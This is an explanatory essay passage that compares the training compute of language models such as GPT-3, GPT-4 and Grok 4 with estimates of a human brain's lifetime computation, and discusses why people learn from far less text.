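Developers first train a language model by having it predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Each prediction is an ordinary run through the model and takes two FLOP per parameter. The program then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change.

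This backward pass takes two calculations for each weight. The program multiplies the weight by the error at its output and adds the result to the error at its input, so that it can correct the layer before as well. It also multiplies the output error by the number that came in through the weight, which shows how the weight itself should change, and adds this to a running total. Each calculation is one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes four FLOP per parameter, and the whole step takes six:

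training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Changing the parameters takes a few more operations, but the program does this only once per batch, and a batch can contain a million tokens or more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* used this rule in 2020, and it is still standard. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters toward the compute needed to run a model.

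*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Multiplying 6 by 1.746×10^11 and 3×10^11 gives 3.14×10^23 FLOP, which matches the paper's total. OpenAI calculated that total in the same way, so the match confirms the arithmetic but not the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The total leaves out attention, which according to the paper usually takes less than 10% of the compute in the models it covers.

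Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts ten FLOP per parameter for each token of these answers. Writing the token takes two and learning from it takes six. Running a second copy of the model as a reference takes the other two, though some developers omit this copy. Developers of leading models usually keep the number of these tokens secret, so outsiders can't use this rule to calculate the models' full training compute.

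### Thirty years of a brain and one training run

When developers don't publish their training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from whatever is known. It estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 from the training hardware and duration. Its figure of 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, is "speculative", with a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. When only test scores are available, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

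The table shows how long a brain would need to do as much arithmetic as each training run. The figures for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, come from *UberWeb*.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s (10^24 FLOP in 30 years) | Brain at 10^18 (10^27 in 30 years) | Brain at 10^21 (10^30 in 30 years) | Brain at 10^25 (10^34 in 30 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
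| GPT-3 | 3.14×10^23 | 10 years | 4 days | 5 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7×10^24 | 54 years | 20 days | 28 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1×10^25 | 670 years | 8 months | 6 hours | 2 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5×10^26 | 4,800 years | 5 years | 42 hours | 15 seconds |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5×10^26 | 16,000 years | 16 years | 6 days | 50 seconds |

GPT-4's training took about 20 times the computation that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in 30 years. If that is the brain's rate, language models take less computation than people to run but more to train. Even Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, took nearly twice the brain's 30-year total to train.

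If the brain runs at 10^18 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training took about half the brain's lifetime compute, and a factor of two is well within the uncertainty of both figures. The training figures are therefore consistent with the view that people and models need about the same amount of computation to become competent. Running compute is a much harder test of the 10^18 estimate, because GPT-4 writing 100 tokens per second uses about 18,000 times less compute than a brain would at that rate.

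In 30 years, a brain at 10^21 FLOP/s would do about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times as much computation as Grok 4's training took. A brain at 10^25 FLOP/s would do about 10^34 FLOP, or 20 million times as much. Models have learned to write, program and do advanced mathematics with thousands of times less than 10^30 FLOP, which counts against the claim that a machine needs that much to learn these things. But this leaves open what a machine could learn with 10^30 FLOP, and nobody can test that soon. At 5×10^17 FLOP per dollar, the training would cost $2 trillion. By Shiller's estimate of their capacity, all the AI chips produced in 2025 would have to run at their peak rate for about three years to do 10^30 FLOP, and for some 30,000 years to do 10^34.

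A defender of 10^21 can therefore blame the models' remaining weaknesses on too little training, and no experiment can yet prove them wrong. Some smaller-scale evidence counts against this explanation. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that its developer, xAI, lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

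The table stops in 2025 because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP, the lifetime compute of a brain running at 10^18 FLOP per second, about half a year after Grok 4. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether anyone will reach this total before June 2027. The largest run would reach 10^30 FLOP around 2030 if the same growth continued, but only if computing became much cheaper or someone spent trillions of dollars.

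### Why models spend so much on training

The gap between models and the high estimates is smaller for training because training a model takes so much more compute than running it. The compute used to train GPT-4 could run it at 100 tokens per second for about 12,000 years. For a brain, 30 years of learning takes only as much computation as 30 years of work.

Steven Byrnes discusses the difference between human learning and AI training in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Growing from a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. For GPT-4 at 100 tokens per second, the ratio is about 12,000, which is still 600 times the human ratio.

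Byrnes reports an explanation by Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI. By the standards of language models, a network as large as the brain should go on learning for millions of years, but early humans died long before that. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study by DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), leads to a similar figure. It estimates how much text makes the best use of a given amount of compute. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the low end of Millidge's estimate for the brain, two of its methods give 292 trillion and 1.4 quadrillion tokens. Someone listening to speech day and night would need almost three million years to hear 292 trillion tokens.

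Training such a model would take 2×10^28 to 9×10^28 FLOP. A brain running at 10^18 FLOP/s would do less than that in 30 years, and one running at 10^21 FLOP/s would do more. This range is not an estimate of what human abilities require, because a model with that much training would presumably know far more than any person. The range is also extrapolated far beyond the models in the study.

Byrnes thinks Shulman's explanation is partly right but doubts that it accounts for most of the difference. He thinks the brain's memory capacity is much too small for the explanation to work. The explanation also fits badly with evidence that people's skills level off, since a brain that had received only a tiny part of its ideal training should keep improving. And the cortex probably learns so differently from a language model that the same rules may not apply, even roughly.

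### Learning from little text

Someone who hears or reads language for four hours a day, at the pace of speech, takes in about 5×10^8 tokens in 30 years. GPT-3 trained on 600 times as many tokens, and Qwen3-8B on about 70,000 times as many. A defender of the high estimates can argue that the extra computation in neurons lets people learn from less text. For example, dendrites might help compute the correction for each synapse, so that a person can learn from a few examples. The low compute needed to run a model doesn't refute this argument, because the model did its learning beforehand, with far more text.

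Counting only words may exaggerate how much less data people learn from than language models do, since people also learn from what they see. The optic nerves carry very roughly 10^7 bits per second, or 10^16 bits in 30 years, while GPT-3's training text comes to about 5×10^12 bits. But people who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason, so sight can't be the main reason people can learn from so much less text.

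A common reply is that compute and data can partly replace each other. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that larger models reached the same performance with fewer examples than smaller ones. A larger model uses more compute per token but learns more from each one.

A comment under Byrnes's post, apparently by Jacob Cannell, applies this idea to the part of the cortex that handles language. If it runs at 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, it does 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP in a lifetime. GPT-3's training took 3×10^23 FLOP, or 30 to 300 times as much, and used almost a thousand times as much text. According to the comment, this is because chips have limited memory but text is plentiful, so developers train a fairly small model on a lot of it. A brain can have many synapses but has little time to learn, so it has a very large network, uses few of its connections at any moment,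 and learns from less data.

If this is right, the brain can learn from little text without a high rate of computation. But the comment doesn't show that the rate is low, because it assumes a low rate. If the whole brain runs at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and a tenth of it handles language, the lifetime total for language is 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. If the brain runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, the total is 10^29 FLOP, or 300,000 times GPT-3's.

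A larger network can also replace only so much data, at least in models like GPT-3. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a formula for a model's error in predicting text:

error = [(8.8×10^13 ÷ parameters)^0.8 + 5.4×10^13 ÷ tokens]^0.095

For GPT-3, the parameter term is about 145 and the token term is 180, for a total of 325. An infinitely large model would have a parameter term of zero, so it could reach the same error with a token term of 325. That corresponds to 1.7×10^11 tokens, still more than half of what GPT-3 used. With the 5×10^8 tokens that a person hears or reads, the token term is over 100,000, so no increase in model size could bring the error down to GPT-3's. The formula is only a rough guide here, because it comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens of text.

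So a larger network alone probably doesn't explain how people learn from so little data. Brains may have a better learning method or useful structure from birth. People may also get better data, since a child can ask questions, try things out and be corrected. Some of this could take a lot of extra computation, but nobody has shown that it does.

Learning grammar seems to take very little computation. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition first held in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, about as many as a child might hear by the early teens. The organisers reported that the winning designs did better on their tests, many of which concern grammar, than some models trained on trillions of words. Training a model of 100 million parameters on that much text, even with a thousand passes, would take only about 8×10^19 FLOP, which a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would do in less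 than a day. But nobody has trained a model to program or do advanced mathematics with so little text, so the argument from scarce data is still open for those abilities.

Learning would have to multiply the brain's compute by 1,000 to raise an estimate from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s. In a language model, learning only triples the compute per token, from two FLOP per parameter to six. In a 2024 addition to his post, Byrnes suggested that a brain needs spare capacity for learning because it has to keep track of many unlikely ideas in case the evidence for one of them grows. He guessed that updating these ideas matters for fewer than 1% of the spikes that arrive at synapses.

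A brain might also do much more work on each example, perhaps by replaying it many times. But 10^15 FLOP/s already allows for some of this extra work. If 1% of that computing power goes to language, then over 30 years the brain does about 2×10^13 FLOP for each token it takes in, which is 20 times as much as GPT-3's training used per token.

### Is the brain's learning algorithm worse?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, has argued that large language models may have a much better learning algorithm than the brain. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that the brain has 100 trillion connections and the models have a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person.

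Hinton's argument concerns how much knowledge a network can store in each connection. GPT-4 had an advantage because it saw far more text, and it probably had more computation per connection too. If it has 1.8 trillion parameters, which is unconfirmed, its training took about 10^13 FLOP per parameter. A brain with 10^14 synapses running at 10^15 FLOP/s does only 10^10 FLOP per synapse in 30 years. GPT-4 could therefore have stored more per connection even if its learning algorithm was no better than the brain's.

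The argument becomes stronger if the brain's rate is higher. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the brain does as much computation per connection as GPT-4's training did, and at 10^21 it does a thousand times more. A brain at 10^21 would have learned fewer facts than GPT-4 despite using almost 50,000 times as much total computation. Someone who accepts that figure has to conclude either that the brain learns very inefficiently or that most of its computation goes into something other than storing facts, such as learning from scarce data or controlling the body. In either case, a machine might learn the same facts with much less computation.

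Hinton also questioned whether people learn faster than models. A person who picks up a new task from a few examples builds on years of earlier learning, so he compared people with models that had already finished their main training. These models can also learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions, and he thought the human advantage then disappeared. But a model with fixed parameters loses what it learned once the examples are no longer in its input, while a person can remember it for years.

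Evolution could also count as part of the brain's training, since it shaped the brain a child is born with. Cotra put the total computation in evolution at about 10^41 FLOP, far more than any lifetime total in the table, but that figure doesn't measure how many FLOP/s one brain performs. In a comparison of learning, evolution corresponds best to the developers' search for a good design, which the training figures also leave out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, most of the compute that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into research and experiments rather than final training runs. The human genome also limits what evolution can pass on. Its roughly three billion letters, at two bits each, hold less than a gigabyte for the whole body, which is enough for a good learning method but far too little for everything a large language model learns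 in training.
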